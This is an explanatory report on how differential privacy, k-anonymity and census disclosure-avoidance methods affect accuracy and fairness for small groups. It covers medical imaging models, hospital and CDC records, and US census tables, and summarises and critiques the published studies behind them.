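In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) used 193,311 chest X-rays of 45,016 patients at University Hospital Aachen in Germany, with 153,502 for training and 39,809 for testing. Radiologists had labeled each image for eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. The researchers pretrained a fairly small network, with 4.9 million parameters, without differential privacy on 210,652 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR,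 a public American collection.

They trained private models at six budgets from ε = 0.29 to ε = 7.89. The table shows the AUC at the two extremes.

| Patients | Training images | Ordinary | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 153,502 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.831 |
| Men | 100,659 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Women | 52,843 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
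| 30–59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60–69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70–79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

At ε = 7.89, men and women each lost about 2.4 points, although there were half as many images of women as of men. The smallest age group, patients under 30, lost the least at both privacy budgets. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think this is because younger patients' X-rays are easier to read. Older patients more often have several illnesses or a pacemaker that shows up in the image, and they find it harder to hold the right position.

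The study concludes that private training largely did not add to discrimination. That is reasonable for sex, but the age gap grew somewhat. The AUC gap between patients under 30 and those over 80 was 3.5 points with ordinary training, 4.2 at ε = 7.89 and 5.2 at ε = 0.29. The added harm fell on the patients who were hardest to diagnose, and they were not a small group.

The loss for each finding likewise had almost no correlation with how many examples the finding had (r = 0.06) and a moderate correlation with how badly the ordinary model did on it (r = 0.44). But with only eight findings, a correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7, so having few examples could still affect the loss.

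The stated epsilons protect single images, not patients, who had about four images each on average.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained a network to detect pancreatic cancer on a second, smaller dataset of 975 abdominal CT scans, without pretraining. Its AUC was 0.997 with ordinary training, 0.993 at ε = 8 and 0.868 at ε = 0.29. The AUC was 1.0 point lower for women than for men with ordinary training, and 1.6 to 3.2 points lower in the private models.

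### Pretraining on everyday photographs

MIMIC-CXR closely resembles the Aachen data, and hospitals will often have no collection that similar for their own task. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) tested whether pretraining on unrelated images would work instead. They pretrained a 72-million-parameter network on ImageNet-21K, a set of 14 million labeled photographs of ordinary objects, then fine-tuned it (continued its training on new data) with DP-SGD on two large X-ray collections.

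On CheXpert, which has 224,000 X-rays, the AUC was 0.900 with non-private fine-tuning, 0.892 at ε = 8 and 0.863 at ε = 1. On MIMIC-CXR, the corresponding AUCs were 0.811, 0.795 and 0.764. The best published non-private models reached 0.930 on CheXpert and 0.840 on MIMIC-CXR.

Suriyakumar and colleagues had also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining alone does not explain the better result. Berrada and colleagues list four changes that mattered, starting with the most important:

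1. They chose a network that works well without batch normalization, a common component that mixes information between the images in a batch and so cannot be used with DP-SGD.
2. They used very large batches.
3. They tuned the noise multiplier carefully.
4. They averaged the parameters over the course of training.

Suriyakumar and colleagues used DenseNet-121, which may have failed partly because it normally relies on batch normalization. An earlier paper from Berrada's team, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), reports 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes at ε = 0.5, using the same general approach. The previous best private result was 47.8%, at ε = 10.

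Berrada and colleagues divided MIMIC-CXR patients by age, sex, race and type of insurance, and by some combinations of these. They subtracted each group's AUC from the overall AUC and averaged the results over 20 training runs. The private models at ε = 8 had about the same disparities as the ordinary ones. The difference in disparity between the two kinds of model varied more for small groups, but it averaged about zero for groups of all sizes.

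The results for the largest disparities were slightly less favorable. Stronger privacy widened these disparities, which shrank as epsilon rose from 0.5 to 8. Compared with ordinary models, the private models had smaller maximum disparities by age and insurance but larger ones by race and sex.

Berrada and colleagues suspect that earlier private models had wide gaps because they were inaccurate overall. To test this, they trained models on CIFAR-10 without pretraining and compared a private model with 81% accuracy to an ordinary one that they stopped training at about 80%. The two did about equally well on their worst class. But ordinary models don't have to be stopped early, so the relevant comparison for someone in the worst class is between the private model and a fully trained ordinary one, which reached 93%.

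The gap returned when a class had very few examples, even between models with equal overall accuracy. When Berrada and colleagues kept only about 500 cat pictures, a tenth of the original number, the private model at ε = 8 never labeled anything a cat, although it was right about 75% of the time overall. On cars, an easier class, the private model fell well behind ordinary models of the same overall accuracy only when a tenth of the car pictures remained. At 25% or 50%, it kept up with them on both classes.

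### Why more data and pretraining help

DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, to the sum of the clipped gradients, so a larger batch spreads the same noise over more examples. On CheXpert at ε = 8, Berrada and colleagues used batches of 4,096 images and a noise multiplier of 0.91. A group making up 0.9% of the images, the same share as the scarce 8s in the original digit experiment, would have about 37 images in each batch, and their clipped gradients could total up to 41 times the noise. In the digit experiment, with batches of 256, the maximum was about 3 times the noise.

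Larger batches use up the privacy budget faster, because each image takes part in more of the training steps. A larger dataset makes up for this. Berrada and colleagues give a rough rule, with B for the batch size, T for the number of steps, z for the noise multiplier and n for the number of training images:

ε ≈ B√T / (zn)

Rearranging it gives the noise in the average gradient, as a fraction of the clipping limit:

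z/B ≈ √T / (εn)

At the same epsilon, doubling the data halves the noise, as does training for a quarter as many steps. Batch size does not appear in the second formula, but large batches work better in practice because the rule underestimates the privacy loss when z is small, as it has to be with small batches. Large batches also take longer. Fine-tuning on CheXpert at ε = 8 took 42 hours on one of Google's AI chips, compared with about one hour for ordinary fine-tuning.

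Pretraining reduces how much the model has to learn from the noisy gradients. A network that already recognizes edges, textures and shapes uses the private X-rays mainly to learn how those features relate to diagnoses. In Xu and Chen's terms, it starts with stronger features. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that pretraining barely affected their ordinary model but clearly improved the private ones, and that it seemed to help underrepresented groups most.

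### Limits of the remedy

Pretraining data can underrepresent the same patients as the private data. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two networks pretrained, without differential privacy, on retinal photographs. People under 40 supplied 28% of the first network's images and 1.5% of the second's, while people over 70 supplied 4% and 52%. The two networks detected diabetic eye disease about equally well overall, but the first had an AUC 7.3 points higher for young patients and 4.7 points lower for old ones. Private fine-tuning would be unlikely to correct such a difference for a group that is also rare in the hospital's own data.

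The privacy guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. If John Doe's X-ray is in MIMIC-CXR, the Aachen model's epsilon does not limit his risk. Berrada and colleagues do not consider this a major limitation because non-sensitive public data are widely available, but they advise choosing such data carefully. Their largest models, which they did not use for X-rays, were pretrained on 4 billion images that Google had collected from public web pages. The people in those images may not have agreed to this use, and a network can memorize a photograph whether or not it was public. Engineers could also pretrain with differential privacy, but the model would then have to learn its features from noisy gradients.

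Many hospitals have too little data to train models this way. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that most of the medical AI algorithms approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had fewer than 1,000 training cases.

Small datasets also make harm hard to detect. In the pancreatic cancer experiment, the difference in AUC between ordinary training and ε = 8 was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), but the test set had only 325 scans, about 77 of which showed women with a tumor. If the ordinary model caught 90% of those tumors and the private model only 80%, a standard comparison of the two rates would find the difference significant only about 40% of the time. Finding no significant difference for a group this small is therefore weak evidence that private training did it no harm.

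### Medical studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports private training for chest X-rays more than for other medical data. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025 and found that strong privacy often reduced accuracy severely, particularly for complex or underrepresented kinds of data. The journal version, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reports that accuracy fell from 69.1% to 43% in classifying skin images at ε = 3, and from 99.1% to 88.3% in recognizing speech disorders at ε = 0.9. In the speech study, private training harmed some age groups more than others. Changing the clipping and noise during training does not seem to recover enough accuracy for skin images, since *Step-Wise Dual Dynamic DPSGD* reports a gain of at most 1 point over an earlier adaptive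 method.

The journal version of the review cites only five studies that examine fairness. Tayebi Arasteh led three of them and is also an author of the review, so the reassuring findings on fairness depend heavily on one research group.

Training choices greatly affect the accuracy of models trained with differential privacy. In *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, one network's accuracy at distinguishing normal and abnormal scans fell from 96.4% to 85.8% with differential privacy, and another's fell to 49.9%, about the level of guessing. Both used an epsilon of roughly 270, which gives almost no formal protection. Another team's breast cancer model, cited in *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, was trained on balanced data with carefully tuned settings and reached 96.1% accuracy at ε = 1.9, about the same as an ordinary model.

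*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares X-ray models pretrained on ImageNet, on 1.7 billion web images and on 153,255 X-rays, at budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 9. Its main finding is that the kind of image affects the privacy-utility trade-off more than the method of pretraining does. One of the models pretrained on X-rays used differential privacy during pretraining as well, which extends protection to the patients in the pretraining data.

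Training without differential privacy also leaves some patient groups at greater privacy risk than others. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* examines the 1% of emergency department records that were most exposed to membership inference. Records of Black patients were 31% more common among them than in the dataset as a whole, and records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, were 126% more common.

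Simpler measures can reduce this exposure, though without any guarantee. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* trained small classifiers on top of frozen pretrained X-ray networks. For one of those networks, membership inference attacks had an AUC of 0.907 against a classifier with an extra layer, trained for 30 epochs, and 0.694 against a linear one that diagnosed about as well. Removing demographic information from the features narrowed age gaps in missed diagnoses but did not make the attacks less successful.

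Memorization can also harm the patients whose records a model has learned. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that models trained on a patient's earlier records were more likely to miss a new condition in that patient than models trained without those records. For example, if a patient's chest X-ray in the training data was clear, the model may lean toward calling the next one clear too. Differential privacy reduced this effect, but even at ε = 1, memorization still changed predictions significantly for a substantial share of records.

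## Hospital records and survey data under k-anonymity

Many hospitals and health agencies protect privacy by changing records before releasing them, rather than by changing how a model learns from them. They often use k-anonymity, which requires every combination of identifying traits to appear in at least k records. Meeting this requirement can blank only a few percent of a file and still erase most of its rare diagnoses, or the race of most patients in a small group. It can also widen accuracy gaps between groups in models trained on the data, and mislead researchers who use the data to look for unequal treatment.

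### Rare diagnoses in Mannheim

In *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss* (2026), Kamdje Wabo, Sokolowski and colleagues applied k-anonymity to 719,387 inpatient stays at University Hospital Mannheim in Germany between 2010 and 2024. They used two quasi-identifiers, the patient's main diagnosis and the length of stay. The hospital had recorded 7,715 different diagnosis codes. ARX, a widely used anonymization program, sorted the records into groups of at least k and replaced the lengths of stay with group averages. It blanked both values in any record that did not fit into a large enough group.

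| | Original | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with blanked values | 0 | 0.77% | 1.71% | 2.62% |
| Diagnosis codes left | 7,715 | 4,814 | 3,803 | 3,256 |
| Overlap with the original codes | 1 | 0.624 | 0.493 | 0.421 |
| Broad diagnosis categories left | 1,404 | 1,170 | 1,059 | 979 |

The overlap is the number of codes that appear in both versions of the data divided by the number that appear in either. Anonymization adds no codes, so the overlap is the share of the original codes that remain.

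At k = 15, the program blanked 18,858 stays and 4,459 codes disappeared, so the lost codes averaged at most about four stays each. The codes lost between k = 10 and k = 15 had about 12 each. The program therefore seems to have blanked nearly every code with fewer than k stays and left the others unchanged.

A31, a category of rare infections by relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium, lost 78% of its records at k = 15. At least 15 records must have survived to satisfy the rule, so the category started with more than 60. Merging its detailed codes into one would have kept every record, although researchers could then no longer tell a lung infection from a skin infection. Kamdje Wabo and colleagues did not allow merging because they wanted to measure the effect of suppression alone, but a publisher who allowed it would lose fewer diagnoses.

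The lengths of stay changed as much at k = 5 as at k = 15. The mean fell from 6.5 days to 4.7, and the standard deviation from 9.7 days to 3.3, because averaging removed most of the very long stays. The program's measure of information loss stayed below 10% throughout, so it did not reflect these changes.

Kamdje Wabo and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to check whether diagnoses still explained how long patients stayed. The share of variation explained by diagnosis appeared to rise from 29% to 84%, and the model's typical error to fall from 8.6 days to 1.5. Neither change was a real improvement, because averaging had erased most of the differences between patients with the same diagnosis, leaving much less variation to explain. A hospital that tested a model only on anonymized records could be misled in the same way.

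The ranking of diagnoses by length of stay hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between the original and anonymized versions. But the correlation covers only the diagnosis categories that remained after anonymization, and at k = 15, 425 of the original 1,404 categories were missing. About 7% of the remaining categories switched from longer-than-average to shorter-than-average stays or the reverse. Prostate cancer patients, for example, stayed about as long as the typical patient in the original data, but about a day less in the k = 5 version.

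The Mannheim results concern rare diagnoses, not demographic groups. Kamdje Wabo and colleagues left out age and sex to keep the experiment simple, and they did not test a predictive model on new patients. A model trained on the k = 15 file could not learn to recognize the 4,459 missing diagnoses, but the study does not show how much this would reduce accuracy for any group of patients. The researchers expect greater losses in files with more quasi-identifiers, since each one added splits the patients into smaller groups.

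### Similar rules applied to race

The Texas rule described earlier has a threshold of 10 patients of the same race at a hospital. Texas does not release the unaltered records, so Xu and Zhang tested its rules on the records of 486,924 patients discharged from 244 hospitals in another large state during one quarter.

| Group | Patients | Average per hospital |
|---|---|---|
| White | 359,010 | 1,471 |
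| Black | 53,115 | 218 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 2,293 | 9.4 |
| Native American | 1,436 | 5.9 |

The average hospital had too few Asian or Native American patients to keep their race on file. Patients are not spread evenly across hospitals, so some would have had enough.

One outcome in these data was failure to respond to treatment, which hospitals had recorded for about 4% of patients. The Texas rules removed the race of every Native American patient who had not responded, so Xu and Zhang could not estimate how Native American patients compared with others on this outcome. Anyone with only the altered file would find no treatment failures among patients still listed as Native American.

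The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept every record when it published its COVID-19 case files. Lee, Dupervil and colleagues (2021) explain in *Protecting Privacy and Transforming COVID-19 Case Surveillance Datasets for Public Use* that the agency set k to 5 and replaced individual values with "NA" until each remaining combination appeared at least five times. In their example of ten records, one person had a unique combination of sex, age band and race, so the CDC's program blanked the sex and race but kept the age band. This approach keeps the total case count correct, but the count for a small group can be too low.

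The CDC published two versions, each with 8,405,079 records by December 2020. The public file had three quasi-identifiers: sex, age band, and race and ethnicity. The file for approved researchers also had state, county and whether the person was a health care worker. Two sexes, nine age bands, two kinds of worker status and about 3,100 counties make more than 110,000 combinations before race is considered. If cases were spread evenly, each combination would have about 75 records, and a racial group with 1% of all cases would average less than one record in each. Adding the county makes the file more useful for studying local outbreaks but forces the CDC to blank far more values for small groups.

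Lee and colleagues say that data managers tried to blank as few values as possible. That limits the total loss but does not spread it evenly. Lee and colleagues do not report how many values the CDC blanked for each racial group, but they advise researchers to account for the blanks when planning an analysis.

The CDC applies a related rule to its online database of deaths, CDC WONDER, which does not show any count below 10. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease*, used the database to study people who died of Alzheimer's disease with an infection as a contributing cause. They looked up the number of deaths for each combination of racial or ethnic group, type of infection and year from 1999 to 2024. The table shows how many of these counts the database hid. The last column follows from the totals they report.

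| Group | Hidden, all cells | Hidden, three rarest types of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 36.8% | 82% |
| Hispanic | 26.9% | 63% |
| Black | 20.9% | 49% |
| White | 0% | 0% |

The rule hid almost nothing about common infections, even for small groups. Miao and colleagues replaced each hidden count with 5 in their totals and left hidden cells out of their estimates of trends in death rates. As a check, they recalculated the trends for the most affected groups with 1, 5 or 9 deaths in each hidden cell. No trend changed direction, so the study's main findings hold. For the rarest infections, however, a researcher could follow the death rate in every year for White patients but in fewer than one year in five for Asian or Pacific Islander patients.

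### Models trained on k-anonymous data

The hospital and CDC studies show which data disappear, but not how a model trained on the remaining data would perform. Arcolezi and colleagues tested this on the Adult and ACS Income earnings data and on COMPAS, this time predicting whether an offender had a high risk score. They raised k from 1, which gives no protection, to 100 and repeated each experiment 40 times.

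Arcolezi and colleagues assumed the worst case for privacy, in which an outsider might know everything about a person except the answer the model has to predict. They therefore treated every other attribute as a quasi-identifier, which the anonymization program could coarsen. The program could also delete up to 20% of the records. The researchers then coarsened the test records in the same way.

The study's main measure of group fairness was the equalized-odds difference, calculated in this case as the gap between groups in the share of high earners the model correctly identifies. On Adult, the difference between men and women was 0.2 without anonymization and nearly 0.8 at k = 100. A difference of 0.8 could mean, for example, that the model recognizes 90% of high-earning men and only 10% of high-earning women. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income also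 grew, from 0.38 to almost 0.68.

Arcolezi and colleagues write in their abstract that anonymization can worsen group fairness by up to "four orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of 10,000. But their results section describes a fourfold increase, which matches the rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

Even the fourfold increase is probably near the upper end of what a real release would cause. Publishers often treat only a few attributes as quasi-identifiers, as the CDC did with three in its public file. Arcolezi and colleagues also set the income threshold at the median by default, and their later tests showed that gaps between groups tended to be widest when the threshold was near the median and were narrower when it was below the 30th percentile or above the 70th.

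The result is also weak evidence about small groups. Women make up about a third of Adult, and when Arcolezi and colleagues compared racial groups in the same data, the gaps grew only slightly and only at some values of k. On COMPAS and ACS Income, at least two of the three group fairness measures got worse in comparisons by gender and by race. The study therefore supports the claim that k-anonymity can make a model less fair, but not that the smallest groups lose the most.

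Arcolezi and colleagues trained models on 10% to 100% of each dataset with k fixed at 10, and the effect of anonymization on fairness stayed about the same. The pattern also held for four kinds of model, including random forests and neural networks. Under differential privacy, by contrast, more data means less noise.

Measures of individual fairness, which compare the model's predictions for similar people, often improved as k rose, mainly because coarsening made people look alike. If a 34-year-old nurse and a 58-year-old executive both appear in the data as "30–59, employed", the model has to give them the same prediction, so it scores well for consistency even if the prediction is wrong for one of them. Arcolezi and colleagues warn against treating such gains as real improvements, because a company could use them to make an unfair model look fair. One of the gains is also doubtful because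 they treat a lower score on that measure as better, but the formula they print counts matching predictions, so a lower score would mean less consistency.

To test the effect of deleting records, the researchers kept k at 10 and let the program delete up to 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the data. On Adult, moderate deletion slightly narrowed the gaps between racial groups, perhaps because it removed outliers. On ACS Income, the gaps stayed the same or grew. The mixed results suggest that coarsening caused much of the harm to group fairness, although the experiment does not completely separate the effects of coarsening and deletion. Predictions for similar people became less consistent as the program deleted more records.

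Arcolezi and colleagues recommend a moderate setting, such as k = 10, and suggest filling in missing values where possible instead of deleting whole records. They could not forbid deletion, because at high values of k the program could not make the data k-anonymous without deleting more than 15% of the records.

### Hiding real disparities and creating false ones

Researchers and courts also use anonymized data to check whether an employer or a hospital treats groups unequally. Xu and Zhang examined how anonymization affects two common tests:

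- A significance test asks whether the difference between two groups is larger than chance would explain. US courts often use it in employment discrimination cases.
- A ratio test asks whether one group's rate is at least some multiple of the other's, often twice. Courts use it in lawsuits over harmful products.

The tests can disagree even on unaltered data. If an employer promotes 30% of one group and 70% of another, the ratio is above 2, but with only 10 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. If the rates are 40% and 60% with 50 people in each group, the difference is statistically significant, but the ratio is only 1.5.

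Xu and Zhang compared methods that remove detail, such as k-anonymity, with methods that add noise, such as differential privacy.

| | Significance test | Ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| Removing detail | False disparities more likely than missed ones | Either error, depending on the data |
| Adding noise | Missed disparities likely, false ones rare | Both errors about equally likely |

Removing detail can create a false disparity because it makes people within a group look more alike. Suppose a publisher puts records with the same traits into sets of k and replaces each person's outcome with the set's average. The difference between the groups stays the same, but the outcomes vary less, and standard software treats the k identical values as k separate people. Xu and Zhang show that the reported standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimate, shrinks by a factor of √k. At k =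 5, a difference of one standard error, which could easily be chance, would look like 2.2 standard errors and pass the usual significance cutoff of about 2. In the Mannheim data, the unexplained variation in length of stay similarly fell to about a tenth of its original value.

A ratio test does not account for the spread of the data, but it is sensitive to deleted outliers. Many quantities, such as hospital bills, have many small values and a few very large ones, and the large ones are the easiest to single out. For an exponential distribution, which has this shape, deleting the 10 most isolated of 100 values lowers the average by about a quarter. (Xu and Zhang put the change at 45%, but their own formula gives 31% and does not account for the smaller number of values left.) If one group's average bill were 2.3 times another's and only the first group lost its outliers, the ratio would fall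 to about 1.7, and the disparity would no longer pass the test.

Noise increases the spread, so a real difference is harder to tell from chance. Xu and Zhang prove an upper limit on how often a test can detect a real disparity under differential privacy. In their example with 100 records, the detection rate falls from 80% to about a third at ε = 0.001. Few publishers would choose such a small privacy budget. At ε = 0.01, the same formula allows a detection rate of nearly 98%, so the theorem barely limits detection at the budgets people actually use.

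The experiment on the hospital records is more informative. In 100 runs of a differentially private analysis at ε = 1, 99% missed the one statistically significant disparity in patients' response to treatment.

K-anonymity distorted the same records in both directions:

- Even k = 2 produced a false disparity in how ill Asian patients were on admission.
- Hispanic patients appeared significantly less ill than others under the Texas rules and significantly more ill under k-anonymity with k = 5. The original data showed no significant difference.
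- The odds that an Asian patient would fail to respond to treatment were 2.79 times those of other patients in the original data, but only 1.52 times at k = 2. A test that required a ratio of 2 would have missed the disparity.

The last result is probably based on few people. If hospitals recorded the response to treatment equally often for every group, the data would include it for only about 100 Asian patients, so blanking a few values could change the ratio considerably.

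Xu and Zhang recommend treating a significant disparity in noisy data as at least as strong as one in the original data, and a significant disparity in k-anonymous data as a reason to investigate further.

### Changing majority records to protect minority ones

Standard k-anonymity protects a small group by changing that group's own records. In *Robin Hood*, Brown, Clayton and colleagues (2024) developed a method of the same name that changes records from the majority instead. They did so because publishers usually choose settings that work best for the dataset as a whole, which can leave minority groups with both the least useful data and the highest risk of identification.

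Ordinary k-anonymity programs apply fixed rules, so they change all records with the same traits in the same way. The Robin Hood program makes random changes, so an outsider cannot be sure that a record matching someone belongs to that person. It changes majority records to make minority records harder to identify, so the minority records can keep more of their detail.

A simple example, which is not Brown and colleagues' own algorithm, shows how such a scheme can work. The invented clinic in the first section had 41 White patients and three Native American patients aged 40–59, and suppression at k = 5 removed all three. Suppose the clinic instead relabels two randomly chosen White patients as Native American. An outsider looking for one of the real Native American patients now finds five matching records and has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. All three real records keep their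 race, age and diagnosis.

The scheme makes the data about both groups less accurate. The White group loses about 5% of its records in that age band, and two of the five records listed as Native American are false. If two of the three Native American patients had kidney damage, compared with 10% of the White patients, the published rate for Native Americans would average 44% instead of 67%. A researcher who knew how many records the clinic had switched could correct for this on average. With so few patients the corrected figure would still be uncertain, but suppression would have left no figure.

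Brown and colleagues tested Robin Hood on simulated data and real census data, where it estimated disparities more accurately and consistently than standard k-anonymity methods. It also gave every record equal privacy protection "at expectation", or on average over the random changes, though some people may have less protection than others in any single release. These results do not show whether a model trained on the altered records would work better for small groups.

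Brown (2024) proves in a doctoral dissertation, *Identifying and Addressing Constraints to Fair De-identification and Data Sharing*, that in most real situations no de-identification method can make data equally private and equally useful for everyone. A publisher therefore has to choose which inequality to reduce and whose records will lose accuracy. Brown describes the protection that majority records provide as altruistically donated, but the publisher, not the patients, decides to provide it.

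## Noise and suppression in US census tables

The US Census Bureau has used several methods to hide individuals in its population tables, so researchers can compare the methods on the same population. From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau swapped households between neighborhoods, and in 2020 it added random noise. Both methods caused similar errors in block-level counts of racial groups, typically about three people, which can be more than the group's entire population on the block. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned both methods and told it to publish less detail instead. This change removes the deliberate errors, but probably also many figures for small groups.

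### Record swapping

The smallest area in the census is the block, and half of the populated blocks in 2010 had 23 people or fewer. As Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, the swapping program picked households in small blocks at random, with a higher chance for those with unusual traits or few neighbors, and exchanged each with a similar household in another block. Swapped households had the same number of adults and children, so every block kept its exact total and voting-age population. Most swaps were local, which kept counts for larger areas nearly exact.

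The racial counts could change, however. If the records of the only Native American family in a block were swapped with those of a White family of the same size in another block, the published table would show the right number of adults and children but no Native Americans.

The Bureau gave up swapping because it no longer hid people well. *Differential Privacy and Swapping* (Christ, Radway and Bellovin, 2022) reports that in 2018 Bureau researchers used the published 2010 tables to rebuild individual records, and 46% of the rebuilt records matched the originals exactly. Using commercial databases as well, the researchers could learn the race of 17% of respondents. Swapping more households would not have been enough. In a Bureau test on 1980 data, an attacker could still identify about 13% of people even with half of all households swapped. The Bureau also had to keep its swapping rate and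 rules secret, so nobody outside could work out how wrong a count might be.

### The 2020 noise system

The Bureau replaced swapping with the TopDown Algorithm, which Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*. For the tables that states use to draw voting districts, the algorithm sorts people into 2,016 types by voting age, Hispanic origin, race and kind of housing. It counts each type in every area and adds random noise from a bell-shaped distribution to the counts.

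The Bureau states its privacy budget in ρ (rho), a measure that suits this kind of noise and can be summed across counts. The total was 2.63, which corresponds to ε = 19.61 at a δ of one in 10 billion. Officials divided it among six levels of geography (nation, state, county, tract, block group and block) and then among sets of counts within each level, such as the 63 race categories. Each person is counted at every level, so all the shares come out of the same budget.

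A set of counts that receives a share ρ of the privacy budget gets noise with a standard deviation of 1/√ρ. If a set receives a tenth of the total budget, its counts are typically off by about 2 people, and if it receives a hundredth, by about 6. More accurate county figures therefore mean less accurate block figures, unless the Bureau loosens the overall privacy guarantee. Within a set, the noise has the same standard deviation for large and small places.

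The raw noisy counts can be negative, and the counts for the blocks in a tract may not add up to the tract's count. A second step, called post-processing, works down from the nation to the blocks. At each level it adjusts the counts to whole numbers that are zero or more, stay close to the noisy counts and add up to the level above. It also keeps state populations and the number of housing units in each block exact.

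This step introduces bias. Suppose a tract has ten blocks, and all ten of its Native American residents live in one of them. The noise is 0 for that block and −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for the others, so the noisy counts still add up to 10. Raising the four negative counts to zero brings the total to 17, so the program has to remove 7 people. If it reduces the positive counts as evenly as possible, the block with 10 Native American residents falls to about 8, and the other two appear in blocks where no Native Americans live. The raw noise averages out to zero over many runs, but this bias does not, because negative counts can only go up.

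Kenny and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in total populations. TopDown overcounted small blocks, block groups and voting precincts by about 2 to 3 people on average and undercounted large ones. They also compared two independent runs of the program on the 2010 census. The errors from the two runs had a correlation of 0.45 for block populations and 0.57 for town and city populations. If the errors had been purely random, the correlations would have been close to zero.

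### How large the errors are

The Bureau published both the raw and the adjusted counts from one of these runs. Because the raw noise averages zero, researchers can measure the bias without the confidential records by averaging the difference between the two counts over many areas. Kenny and colleagues (2023) also compared the privacy errors with the Bureau's estimates of its errors in counting people.

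| Source of error | Average error in a block's population |
|---|---|
| People missed or counted wrongly | 5.5 |
| Data entry, wrong location and similar mistakes | 1.5 |
| Raw noisy counts | 39.1 |
| TopDown after adjustment | 4.9 |
| Swapping | 0 |

The adjustment that biases counts for small places also removes most of the noise, so most users would have been worse off with only the unadjusted noisy counts. Researchers can still use the unadjusted counts for careful statistical work because they know the noise's exact distribution.

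Swapping was more accurate for total population only because the Bureau had chosen to keep that figure exact. For racial and ethnic groups, the typical block-level error was about 3 people, with little evidence of a difference between the two methods. The errors were about as large in small places as in big ones, so they are trivial for counties but can exceed the population of a small group in a block. Block-level race figures have contained deliberate errors since 1990, but users could not measure them until the Bureau released the noisy counts in 2023.

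### Which method protects minority groups

Kenny and colleagues (2023) measured the swapping the Bureau did, which its own researchers had shown to be unsafe. Christ and colleagues asked how accurate swapping would be if it protected people better. They built artificial populations of 600 to 1,500 people, modeled on neighborhoods in nine counties, and swapped between 1% and 100% of the records. A simulated attacker knew everyone's age, race and household size and tried to find their records to learn whether they were Hispanic.

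In a mostly uniform neighborhood in Washington County, 38 of 1,090 residents belonged to minority groups. When no records were swapped, an attacker identified between 30% and 80% of the 38, depending on how finely the data gave ages, but at most about 4% of all 1,090 residents. Even with 80% of records swapped, the attacker could identify roughly a tenth of the 38 in two of the three versions of the data. In a neighborhood in diverse Alameda County, the risk to minority residents was nearly five times the risk to the neighborhood as a whole.

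Swapping also distorted the figures for diverse neighborhoods. If a program replaces a share κ of a neighborhood's records with random ones from the whole state, a group's share of the neighborhood changes on average by

κ × |β − α|

where α is the group's share of the neighborhood and β its share of the state. With 10% of records swapped, a neighborhood that is 60% Asian in a state that is 15% Asian would appear to be 55.5% Asian. A neighborhood with the same mix as the state would not change on average.

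In Alameda, swapping kept the share of identifiable people below 0.5% only when more than 20% of records were swapped. At those rates, swapping produced less accurate race figures than differential privacy did at nearly every ε from 2 to 10. In Cibola County, which is also diverse, many racial and ethnic groups lost at least a quarter of their counted members at swap rates above 20%, while almost none did with differential privacy noise at ε = 5.5.

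These results are stronger evidence against heavy swapping than they are in favor of the 2020 system. Christ and colleagues drew replacement records from the whole state, while the Bureau swapped mostly within small areas, which preserves local patterns better. Their noise program left out TopDown's adjustment step. They also could not run the same attack on the noisy tables, which contain no individual records, so the case for differential privacy there depends on its mathematical guarantee.

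Researchers dispute how much protection people gained in practice. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues used surnames and local census figures to guess the race of 5.8 million North Carolina voters. The guesses were wrong 15.1% of the time with both the 2010 census and a noisy version of it at ε = 12.2. Specialists in differential privacy replied that such guesses do not breach privacy, since they work equally well for people whose answers are not in the data.

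### Voting districts and the Bureau's changes

Kenny and colleagues (2021) also tested how the noise would affect voting districts, using demonstration data that the Bureau released in April 2021. At ε = 12.2, precinct populations were off by an average of 18 people, or about 1%. Counts tended to be too low in racially mixed precincts and too high in uniform ones. One likely reason is that the Bureau tuned the program mainly for the largest racial group in each place. It aimed to get that group's share within 5 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time in places with 500 people or more.

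Small errors in precinct populations mattered because the law strictly limits how much district populations can differ. The researchers drew 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts that kept every district within 0.1% of equal population according to the noisy data. When they used the 2010 census figures instead, 9,915 of the maps had at least one district outside that limit.

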